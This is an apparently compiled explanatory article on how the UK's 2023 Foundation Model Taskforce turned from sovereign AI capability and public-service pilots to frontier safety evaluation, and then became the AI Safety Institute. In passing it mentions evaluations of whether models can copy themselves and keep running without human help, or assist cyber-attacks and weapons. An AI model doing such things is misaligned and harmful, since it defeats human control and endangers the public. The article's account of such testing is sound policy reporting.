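# The UK Foundation Model Taskforce and its 2023 turn from sovereign AI capability to frontier safety

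## What the Taskforce was and how its name changed

In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to build national capability in AI. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and said its mission was to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI models. In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which is now called the AI Security Institute.

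The Taskforce was a team inside a government department and was never a regulator. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, called it "a start-up inside government" in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), though the department's most senior official was accountable for its spending in the usual way. Ministers said they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 with its own budget and fast approvals.

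OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, later called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Google and Anthropic, another American company, soon had their own chatbots, Bard and Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 scored around the human median on calculus questions, on which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored below most humans. That same month the government committed about £900 million to computing and published a white paper on regulating AI, with five principles that ministers recalled in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Public warnings about AI were also growing. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) reported Hogarth's appointment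 in June alongside a call from experts to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had just pitched London as a home for AI regulation, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). Britain was also to host a summit on the technology's risks, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

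### Foundation models, frontier AI, compute and evaluations

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very large amount of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Each of the models behind ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, translate it and write a computer program. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government prepared for the Bletchley summit, describes how companies make these models. During pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents and learns to predict the next word. This stage produces most of the model's abilities and accounts for most of the cost. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets so that it does specialised work or behaves as the developer wants.

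Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The discussion paper defined them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". GPT-4 qualified in 2023, but any such model stops qualifying once its successors are clearly better. Nearly all the frontier models of 2023 were foundation models, but a small foundation model that a start-up might build for customer service was far less capable than those at the frontier. The September name therefore covered a narrower range of models than the April name.

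The government called the term "contested", and its documents defined it differently. The October discussion paper excluded powerful systems built for a single purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The November paper on AISI included such systems if they had a high potential for harm.

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers need to train and run AI models. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and Dawn, a machine in Cambridge, are part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded pool of computing for UK researchers. In a November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government put the cost of the pool at £300 million and said it would increase the country's AI supercomputing capacity thirtyfold. The scale of private spending suggests why a government would want such machines. According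 to the discussion paper, the compute used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Developing one of the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds in 2023, and the government expected that to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became one of the Taskforce's partners, had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. Other evaluations test whether a model would help someone carry out a cyber-attack or obtain a weapon.

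Developers cannot pass or fail these evaluations. The government wrote in November 2023 that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Declining to call a system safe also has a technical basis, because users often discover abilities that testers missed before release, and a better prompt or an added tool can draw out new ones from an unchanged model. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much stronger evidence than a test that finds none.

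### Three things "sovereign" can mean

Sovereign capability is a country's ability to build, run or secure access to a technology without depending on foreign firms or governments. In the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April 2023, UK ministers promised "sovereign" capabilities, at one point putting the word in quotation marks, but did not define it. The term can cover at least three different things, and a government can have any one of them without the others.

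One is owning a model. The owner can inspect it, alter it and keep using it whatever a foreign supplier decides. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on national autonomy in AI, describes the Indian company Sarvam AI's model as the country's "first sovereign large language model", part of a state-backed programme worth about $1.14 billion. Britain could have afforded to develop a model of its own in 2023. Going by the government's own cost estimate, £100 million would have paid for a frontier model that year, but it would soon have fallen far short.

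Sovereignty can also mean controlling the computers on which models run. Isambard-AI gives Britain some of this control, since it is in Bristol and public bodies decide who may use it. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), points out that "compute sovereignty" can refer to the location of a data centre, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the chipmaker. Isambard-AI is British by location and ownership, but its chips come from Nvidia, an American company.

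The weakest meaning of "sovereign" is secure access to a model that somebody else owns. The government used the word in roughly this way in February 2025, when its new Sovereign AI unit made an agreement with Anthropic. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes sharing insights on using AI in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive spoke of exploring how Claude could help government agencies. The government did not acquire a model through the deal, and arguably did not get even secure access, because neither the document nor the chief executive mentioned a guaranteed supply.

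The differences would matter most if an American supplier withdrew its model from British customers. A government with its own model could keep using it, provided it also had the machines to run it. A government with only the machines would need a replacement model, perhaps one that was free to download. A government that relied on an access agreement would have only what the agreement guaranteed, which would be very little if the agreement were a voluntary pledge.

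Specialists disagree about how far down this list a country can go and still call itself sovereign. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, criticises partnerships that are merely access agreements and don't build domestic capability. It proposes requiring companies to transfer knowledge and develop technology jointly. Stanford HAI researchers consider a wholly domestic supply of AI too costly for most countries and would settle for a country being able to choose and change its dependencies. They also warn that arrangements short of self-sufficiency can create a false sense of security, because the supplier keeps the leverage. British officials had still not settled the question years after the Taskforce began. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DSIT, the science and technology department, listed a definition of sovereign AI capability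 and a way to measure it among the points at issue.

### The people and the department

Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister from 2022 to 2024, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023 and set out its purpose in the UK government's *Making government deliver for the British people* (2023). The department was eleven weeks old when it announced the Taskforce. When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April.

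Donelan, the department's first Secretary of State, announced the £100 million with Sunak. Four days later she went on maternity leave, as the UK government's biography *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan* records, and she returned on 20 July. Chloe Smith held the post in between, according to the government's biography *Chloe Smith*, and was Technology Secretary when the government appointed the Taskforce's chair. Donelan was back in office for the September renaming and the creation of AISI.

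Hogarth had co-founded Songkick, a concert-finding service that Warner Music bought in 2017, and then the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report, a survey of progress in the field. As chair he reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. According to the UK government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he had agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. The press release also recorded a promise from AI companies to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The pledge was voluntary, and it covered testing the models but gave officials no right to run them in hospitals or schools.

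In April 2023, before Hogarth was involved, ministers asked Matt Clifford to advise on the Taskforce until they found a chair. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a company that backs people who want to start technology businesses, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research for the government. He says on his website that he led the Taskforce's design work. He later represented Sunak in the preparations for the Bletchley summit and became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. He now runs international affairs at Anthropic, one of the companies that promised the Taskforce access to their models.

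### Names and dates

| Date | Name of the body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Sunak and Donelan announce the funding |
| 18 June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | The government appoints Hogarth as chair |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | The government renames the Taskforce |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | The Taskforce becomes AISI; Hogarth stays as chair |
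| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renames AISI |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | The government announces AISI's move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |

Some sources give an earlier date for AISI's creation. Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*), and the Taskforce took the new name a week later. The Taskforce's researchers formed the core of AISI, while the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national capability stayed in DSIT.

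Later accounts also tend to omit the first change of name. The body was called the Foundation Model Taskforce when ministers announced it in April 2023, but in November the UK government wrote that they had announced the "Frontier AI Taskforce". Clifford also uses the later name for the body he helped to design. Readers who start from these accounts could easily assume that the government set up the body to deal with frontier risk from the beginning.

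In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigned responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named the responsible unit as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that houses No. 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. It also includes a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, with a remit for growth and public services. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, but this AI Taskforce is separate from the one that became AISI. AISI had kept its name as of 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026).

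## What the £100 million was meant to buy in April 2023

Ministers announced the £100 million after a four-month campaign for a British large language model. A large language model is a foundation model that works mainly with text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The campaigners included the government's AI advisers and a former prime minister, and most wanted Britain to own such a model. In April ministers used much of the campaign's language but did not promise a model. They promised AI in public services, opportunities for British companies, a say in a much larger computing budget, and safety.

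### The campaign for a British model

The campaign began with *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft memo of December 2022 by the AI Council, a committee of outside experts who advised the government. The council sent the memo to the Science Minister as a letter, according to *AI Council*, a web page by ML@CL, a Cambridge machine-learning group that helped write it. The council warned that the government risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies".

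Much of the council's argument concerned security. Its members thought hostile states were probably already using language models to spread disinformation. They wrote that within two to five years such models might search software for flaws and write the code to exploit them, and that a country's security would then depend heavily on having its own cutting-edge model. They didn't estimate what such a model would cost. They wanted the public sector to become an early customer for existing models, and to use its contracts to build up AI companies with British founders, headquarters and owners. They formally recommended only that government, industry and universities examine the options and draw up a plan.

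Two more appeals followed on 22 February 2023. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" that would support much of the work of public services. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wanted the government to start by commissioning these systems from a consortium of British firms, while setting up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind so that the state had its own experts and owned the technology. They thought there might be only a few months left for policy to help Britain catch up.

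The other appeal is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of a hearing held that day. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the AI Council, asked for a national investment in large language models. Without one, he said, Britain would "have handed over control in a very significant way". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist on the same council, conceded that Britain was not going to compete with Google and Microsoft. She still wanted a sovereign model, such as one trained on NHS records, which are more trustworthy than text from the open internet and, in her view, too valuable to leave to foreign technology. She said the money was "out there" but the project lacked the government's backing. Newspapers nicknamed the idea BritGPT.

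The AI Now Institute points out that politicians already knew the phrase "sovereign capabilities" from the argument over Huawei's place in Britain's 5G network. Many of them distrusted Huawei, a Chinese company. But the companies that worried the AI Council were mostly American, so the danger was dependence on an ally.

British researchers were also short of computers. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), published in March, found that they had fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips between them, while a single public supercomputer in Italy had about 14,000. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google, led the review. His panel asked for at least 3,000 top-specification AI chips straight away, in a new AI Research Resource, and for an exascale computer by 2026, which would do at least a billion billion calculations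 a second. The panel wanted the exascale computer for climate modelling and drug discovery as well as AI.

Ghahramani's panel also described a plan by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, for a "Turing Foundation Model". The institute wanted to build large language models in partnership with government and industry, give the public sector an AI resource it could trust, and train hundreds of PhD students. The panel gave safety only a short passage, which suggested researching how to monitor the use of large computers to train potentially dangerous systems. Some safety researchers found this inadequate. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed giving users different tiers of access to public computers and requiring companies to report training runs.

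The £900 million in the March Budget was the government's response to the panel's requests for computers. EPCC, a supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, reported in *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* that the money was still subject to the usual business cases.

The UK government first announced the Taskforce that same month, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security policy. Ministers said the Taskforce would "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and advise them directly. They gave it no budget, and one of its first tasks would be to propose its own mission. The Refresh's paragraph on the Taskforce does not mention safety.

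The same document let officials interpret "sovereign" loosely. Under its 2021 "own, collaborate, access" policy, the government promised "a clear route to assured access" to AI and four other priority technologies. Officials could meet that standard with a dependable contract for someone else's model, whereas the AI Council's memo had asked for British ownership.

By April the council itself had shifted. *The UK foundation models opportunity*, by a group of its members (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), listed seven things a national capability should do, and owning a British model was not among them. The nearest item was "access to cutting edge AI capabilities" for national security. The first item was a "proving ground" where scientists would test models before anyone deployed them. The members cited as a precedent the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which later became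 part of NASA, and stressed that its laboratory tested aircraft and did not build them. They offered their work to the government to help refine the Taskforce's scope.

This is an early version of what the Taskforce eventually became, and it came from people who had argued for a sovereign model four months earlier. But it was still quite different from the Taskforce's work in September. The council's proving ground would have helped engineers deploy AI on national priorities, and the briefing mainly listed harms such as bias, false information and job losses.

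### What ministers promised on 24 April

In its release of 24 April, the UK government called the £100 million "initial start-up funding". Ministers did not say over what period the Taskforce would spend it or how much would go to each purpose.

Ministers' first promise was to build "sovereign" national capabilities "so our public services can benefit". They spoke of faster diagnosis and drug discovery and of freeing up teachers' time. The AI Council had mainly wanted sovereignty as protection against hostile states and foreign suppliers, but ministers presented it as a means of improving services. Their other main theme was economic growth, and they cited research that broad adoption of these systems could triple national productivity growth. Blair and Hague had reported a similar tripling from research at MIT, though only for AI tools in research and development.

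The release described the spending in one sentence, which said the Taskforce would put the money into "foundation model infrastructure" and into buying AI for public services, giving British innovators new openings. The procurement half is fairly clear and resembles what the AI Council and Blair and Hague had recommended. When a hospital or government department commissions an AI tool from a British company, the company gains revenue and a well-known customer, and private investors become more willing to back it. Blair and Hague cited the US government, which had helped create markets for semiconductors in the 1960s and reusable rockets in the 2010s by being the first buyer.

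"Foundation model infrastructure" is much harder to interpret. It could have meant computers, datasets, software for running other companies' models, or a model that other British organisations could build on. Many people assumed it meant a British model. The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) said the Taskforce would develop foundation models, though ministers had not said so. In October the Bennett School (2023) still described the £100 million as money to explore home-grown AI that could rival Google's Bard.

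Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, said in a comment published by UKAuthority that he expected the Taskforce to take forward "sovereign AI capability of the kind supported by the Turing". The Turing had been planning to build language models, so he may well have had one in mind. But *The Generative AI Revolution* (Merali and Merali, 2023) welcomed the £100 million in May and then asked the government to build a sovereign model, "GB GPT", as a further step. Shabbir Merali, who co-wrote the paper, had been a special adviser to the Prime Minister. He evidently did not think ministers had already committed to a model, and the wording of the release supports that view.

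Ministers also expected the first pilots in public services to launch within six months, by late October 2023. This was the only deadline for the Taskforce's work. Ministers did not say how many pilots there would be, which services would take part or what would count as success.

The Taskforce was also to have a "crucial role" in ensuring that the £900 million for computing strengthened Britain's capability in foundation models. In theory, this could have mattered more than its own budget, which was a ninth of the size. But the Taskforce would influence the spending without controlling it, and the exascale machine was also meant for scientists in other fields, who had their own plans for it.

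The announcement emphasised safety throughout. Its headline referred to "the next generation of safe AI", and ministers wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan, the minister who launched the Taskforce, called the safety and reliability of AI systems "the greatest capability we can develop" and said the Taskforce would prioritise them. Her words are evidence against describing the original Taskforce as a purely industrial project.

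In April, however, safety was mainly a condition for adoption. She wanted systems to be safe so that businesses and the public would trust and adopt them. On this view, a hospital needs to know that a model summarises patients' notes correctly, or doctors will not use it. Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty and one of the council members behind the April briefing, mentioned national security in a supporting quotation. But nobody in the release spoke of AI escaping human control or helping to make weapons, and ministers did not say that the Taskforce would test the leading companies' models.

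### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, written about the 2026 AI Taskforce, lists what made the Vaccine Taskforce, the ministers' declared model, so successful. It had its own budget, fast approvals, measurable aims, such as the number of doses to deliver by a certain date, and the power to act across several departments. It could also place bets quickly, as a venture capital fund does, and accept that some would fail.

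Blair and Hague had drawn a similar lesson in February. They thought the Vaccine Taskforce had succeeded because the government exempted it from normal processes, and they complained that ministers had not reformed those processes afterwards. They also singled out the taskforce's main purchasing tool, the advance market commitment, in which the government promised to buy a product that did not yet exist. This gave companies a reason to develop the product before they knew whether it would work.

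The administrative side of this model transfers to AI fairly well. A small team with an outside chair, a direct line to the Prime Minister and freedom to hire quickly is useful in any field that moves faster than government. Recruitment was a particular obstacle, and Blair and Hague complained of hiring processes that took six months.

Vaccine purchasing is a poor model for buying AI capability. Officials buying vaccines could count doses and rely on clinical trials and an independent regulator to establish whether a product worked. Nobody had defined a unit of "AI capability". Officials could count chips or pilots, but chips might sit idle and pilots might change nothing, and no accepted test could establish that a country had become sovereign in foundation models. Models also become outdated much faster than vaccines did. One that matched the best in the world in April 2023 would have been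 well behind within a year or two, so a single purchase could never be enough.

Vaccine developers faced the risk that their product would fail or that nobody would pay for it, and a government could take on some of that risk. OpenAI did not need Britain as a customer in the same way, since ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and Microsoft was supplying $10 billion. The case for a guaranteed buyer was stronger for British start-ups, which the AI Council said lacked the long-term capital available to their American competitors. A government contract could have made a real difference to them, but it would not necessarily have produced a sovereign model.

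The comparison therefore gave the Taskforce a way of working but no target. Kate Bingham, who led the Vaccine Taskforce, knew from the start that her job was to obtain vaccines, but the chair of the AI body would inherit a list of ambitions and have to decide which came first.

### How far the money would have gone

The American supercomputer Frontier, which broke the exascale barrier in 2022, is a rough guide to the price of large-scale computing. The compute review puts its cost at about $600 million, and HPC-UK's *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023) reports that it has 37,888 graphics processors, the type of chip also used to train AI models. That is about $16,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the machine. The Taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million in April 2023, so at Frontier's price it would have bought a machine with roughly 8,000 chips.

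Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, was more expensive, at roughly $30,000. At that price, £100 million would have bought about 4,000, with nothing left for the network or the building. Neither estimate includes staff or electricity. Frontier draws 22.7 megawatts, so 8,000 of its chips would need nearly 5 megawatts, about as much as 9,000 British homes.

By academic standards, 4,000 to 8,000 chips was a lot. The compute review had recommended 3,000, and French researchers had trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100s in four months. The leading companies had used far more. According to the review, OpenAI had used 10,000 chips in 2020 and Meta 21,400 A100s in 2022. Anthropic had suggested that the American public sector would need about 100,000 to be truly competitive with private laboratories. These chips differ in speed, so the comparison is approximate, but Britain could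 have spent the whole £100 million on hardware and still had fewer chips than OpenAI used in 2020.

The Taskforce could also have paid to train a model on rented machines. Lawrence and colleagues cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, the 2020 model that the early ChatGPT descended from. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at an MIT event in April 2023 that it had cost more than $100 million. The trade publication EM360Tech put the cost of building and constantly improving the GPT models at several hundred million dollars.

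| Comparison | Reported figure | What £100 million (about $125 million) would cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | $5 million to $12 million | 10 to 25 training runs | Lawrence and colleagues |
| Training GPT-4 | More than $100 million | One training run at most | Altman |
| Computing for ChatGPT | $40 million a month | About three months | Bennett School |
| Microsoft's funding of OpenAI | $10 billion | 1.25% | Merali and Merali |
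| Investment in companies pursuing human-level AI, January to March 2023 | More than $11 billion | About one day's investment | Merali and Merali |

The £100 million looks respectable compared with the cost of a single training run, but tiny compared with the companies' funding. The companies' funding is the better comparison for a government that wanted to stay at the frontier, because a laboratory has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and running the finished model, and then train a larger one. Private money in Britain was unlikely to fill the gap. Sam Gilbert, a co-author of the Bennett School's work, thought Britain had no companies "big enough to invest meaningfully in foundation model development", although Hall had told MPs that the money was available.

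In 2023, £100 million might just have paid for a British-owned frontier model, but it would have left no money for pilots and no means of replacing the model. A specialised model was more realistic. The Taskforce could have commissioned something like Hall's NHS model, perhaps by adapting an open model, and Britain would have owned the result. This would have helped hospitals, but it would not have met the AI Council's security argument, which depended on having a model as good as an adversary's. The Tony Blair Institute has since turned against a national chatbot in *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, and favours a national laboratory for open-source AI instead.

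The money could also have put several thousand chips in Britain under public control. That would have helped researchers, but it would have duplicated what the £900 million was for. The sovereignty gained would have depended on what the chips were used for. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain aim for enough domestic computing to run AI models for critical uses rather than try to out-build the United States or China. Running a model takes far less computing than training one at the frontier, so £100 million would have gone further towards this goal.

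Access to other people's models was the most affordable kind of sovereignty, and it fits the April plan best. A British company could have won a contract to build an NHS tool on top of an American model, and ministers could fairly have counted this as a pilot, support for domestic innovation and a better public service. But the tool would have stopped working if Britain had lost access to the model.

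## How the stated remit changed between April and September 2023

The government made AI safety the Taskforce's priority in June 2023, about twelve weeks before renaming it. In the first week of June, ministers still described the body much as they had in April, as a way to build and adopt AI. On 12 June, Sunak presented the same £100 million as money for AI safety. The renaming on 7 September confirmed that decision, though ministers still listed strengthening British capability among the Taskforce's aims.

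The government dropped the word "sovereign" much sooner. The word does not appear in the statement on Sunak's May meeting with the AI companies, the summit announcement, his June speech, the release appointing Hogarth or the September statement to Parliament.

### The May meeting and the summit announcement

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the joint statement issued afterwards, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Such language had not appeared in the April release, but the order of priorities was the same. Sunak spoke of advancing Britain's AI capability and improving its public services, and the chief executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce "to deliver this". The next sentence turned to safety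 and gave the Taskforce the job of developing approaches that would inform international ones.

This was an odd arrangement for a body that was supposed to build sovereign capability. Two of the companies were American and the third belonged to Google, so Sunak was seeking help from the suppliers on whom the AI Council had feared Britain would depend. He could have argued that secure access to other people's models met the weakest meaning of "sovereign", but the statement does not include that argument.

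On the same day, MPs received an older account of the Taskforce from Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, in reply to a question about government support for large language models. Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated whole sentences from the April release but left out the one about "sovereign" capabilities. In its place he wrote that the Taskforce would invest in "key opportunities to support the development of models", which came closer to a promise to pay for model-building than anything ministers had said in April. He also expected the Taskforce to develop several uses for AI, probably in public services and national security.

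The government announced the summit on 7 June, as Sunak prepared to meet President Biden in Washington. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited experts' warning the previous week that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. The government wanted countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI".

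They gave the Taskforce no part in this and mentioned it only further down, in a passage on Britain's strengths in AI, as a body to "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI". The phrase came almost unchanged from the headline of the April release. Officials may have pasted in a standard description, so the passage is weak evidence about what Sunak had decided by then. It does show that the government had not yet publicly connected the Taskforce with the summit.

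### Sunak's speech and Hogarth's appointment

Sunak made the connection five days later, when he opened London Tech Week, an industry event. *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) set out a "strategy for safe AI" in three parts. The first was safety research in Britain, to which he assigned the Taskforce and its whole budget, saying that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The second was international cooperation, including the summit. He turned to the benefits of AI only in the third part, citing £900 million for computing, £2.5 billion for quantum technology, less lesson planning for teachers and quicker diagnoses for NHS patients.

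The £100 million was the same money that ministers had promised in April for "foundation model infrastructure" and public procurement. Public services were still part of Sunak's strategy, but he no longer linked them to the Taskforce. He mentioned the £900 million for computing without giving the Taskforce a say in how the government would spend it. Ministers had promised the Taskforce a role in those decisions in April, but they did not repeat the promise when they appointed Hogarth or when they updated Parliament in September. This omission may have weakened the capability aim more than dropping the word "sovereign" did, because the computing budget was much larger than the Taskforce's own.

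Sunak also described the companies' role differently. In May their chief executives had agreed to help deliver AI capability and better public services. Less than three weeks later, he announced that the companies had pledged early or priority access to their models so that the government could build better evaluations.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood told its clients in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) that the speech continued a "policy shift away from an innovation-first approach". That describes the change to the Taskforce reasonably well, but it overstates the change in the government's wider policy. Sunak spent much of the speech promoting Britain's tax rules, visas and stock-market reforms to technology businesses. Growth was no longer the main purpose of the Taskforce's £100 million, but it remained one of his five priorities for the government.

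The UK government included the new order of priorities in the Taskforce's remit on 18 June, when it appointed Hogarth. Safety research would be "a key focus" in the months before the summit. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and contribute to "international guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. Ministers did not mention pilots in public services or procurement from British companies.

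They still promised, much lower down, that the Taskforce would "help build UK capabilities in foundation models". But the same sentence ended with the Taskforce using Britain's strengths to tackle the models' safety problems, so even this promise was now partly about safety. The use of the word "infrastructure" had also shifted towards safety. In April it had meant unspecified infrastructure for foundation models, and in June ministers used it for shared international arrangements on safety and security.

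The Taskforce also had a new deadline. Under the April plan, it was to launch its first pilots by late October. From 18 June, its main task for the autumn was to prepare research for the summit, which the government later scheduled for early November. A small team with a newly appointed chair would have struggled to do both at once.

Hogarth described the purpose of the money more narrowly than the ministers who appointed him. In the release, they had said it was for seizing opportunities as well as for advancing safety and reliability. Hogarth wrote on Twitter, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", in a thread quoted in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement. Computer Weekly's report of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, likewise described the body as the government's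 "taskforce on artificial intelligence (AI) safety".

Hogarth's testimony to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published in *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), is the best evidence that more than the wording changed. He recalled that his core instruction on taking the job was to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help the government decide on guardrails for the technology. He was speaking on 12 September, five days after the renaming, and may have remembered the instruction as clearer than it was. But his account fits Sunak's speech and his own call for recruits in June. It also implies that the April list of aims was never his working brief as chair.

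### What ministers told Parliament over the summer

On 4 July Sunak told the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of the Commons committees question the Prime Minister, that the government had set up and funded the Taskforce "specifically in its early phase to focus on safety research", according to the UK Parliament transcript. This does not match the April plan for pilots, and ministers had not mentioned an early safety phase then. Sunak was presenting a decision made in June as the Taskforce's founding purpose. His wording also implied that a later phase would involve something else.

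He also gave safety research a purpose beyond encouraging adoption. He said the government had to decide which safeguards it wanted from developers, possibly watermarks, licences for large training runs or disclosures before release, and the Taskforce's research would help it choose. He thought the first stages might not need legislation if officials had access to the models and could evaluate them.

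The meaning of "capability" also changed. Sunak told the committee that Britain already had "good capability" in safety research and could develop it further. Donelan had made this shift easier in April by describing safety itself as a capability. Ministers could therefore keep promising capability while meaning expertise in testing models rather than the ability to build or supply them.

The rest of the department changed its language gradually. On 26 June, Scully replied to an MP's question about how the government scrutinised AI companies and put building "UK capabilities in foundation models" ahead of safety. On 20 July, he wrote that the Taskforce would "advance vital safety research" and so prepare for the safe adoption of AI, and did not mention British capability. The June answer, given two weeks after Sunak's speech, is only weak evidence against a change by mid-June. Scully's answers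 could reproduce old text, as they had in May, and Sunak and Hogarth were the ones deciding what the Taskforce did.

In August ministers chose Bletchley Park for the summit. They said in the UK government's announcement, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, that the talks would promote action on safety "at the frontier of AI technology". Two weeks later they renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

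### The renaming on 7 September

Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that it was renamed because of "frontier risks". For example, an AI system that approached human ability at writing software could make cyber-attacks more dangerous, and one that was better at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. He wrote that the Prime Minister had given the Taskforce the mission of building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests for these risks, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

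Hogarth wrote about the government's own capability to work on the most advanced models and assess their risks. He called this "state capacity". It would give Britain some independence, since officials would no longer have to accept a company's word that its model was safe. But it was not sovereignty in any of the usual senses, and officials needed the companies' permission to test the models.

The progress report contains no plans for pilots, procurement or support for British AI companies. The closest it comes to public services is the appointment of a GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard, to the advisory board, partly to speak about the use of AI on the "frontlines of society".

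Ministers described a broader body in their announcement the same day. A summary by the technology trade association techUK, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, lists its jobs as researching AI safety, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening UK capabilities. Hogarth promised in the government's press release that the work would "also strengthen our leading AI sector", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023). The same article said the government had created the body in April to pursue safety research, although that brief dates from June.

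Hogarth appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September, where Baroness Harding asked whether the Taskforce was concentrating on risks rather than opportunities for Britain. "No, not at all," he replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He feared that delay on cyber and biological threats could lead to large-scale harm, and he had learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing. Once the government had "got to grips with" the dangers, it could start to think about the opportunities. In the meantime, he would build capacity in other areas.

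Hogarth's approach made sense for a team with seven weeks to prepare for a summit, but as a plan for the whole £100 million it was seriously weak, because the first step had no obvious end. Hogarth told the same committee that the computing power devoted to AI models might grow as much as a millionfold within a decade, with "breathtaking" results. If he was right, the risks would keep changing and the Taskforce would never finish understanding them. Neither he nor Sunak said when the next phase would begin, or what the Taskforce would have to achieve first.

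### What remained of the capability aim

In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, ministers said they chose the new name to acknowledge the Taskforce's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". This wording suggests the Taskforce already had that role, which is consistent with a change of priority in June.

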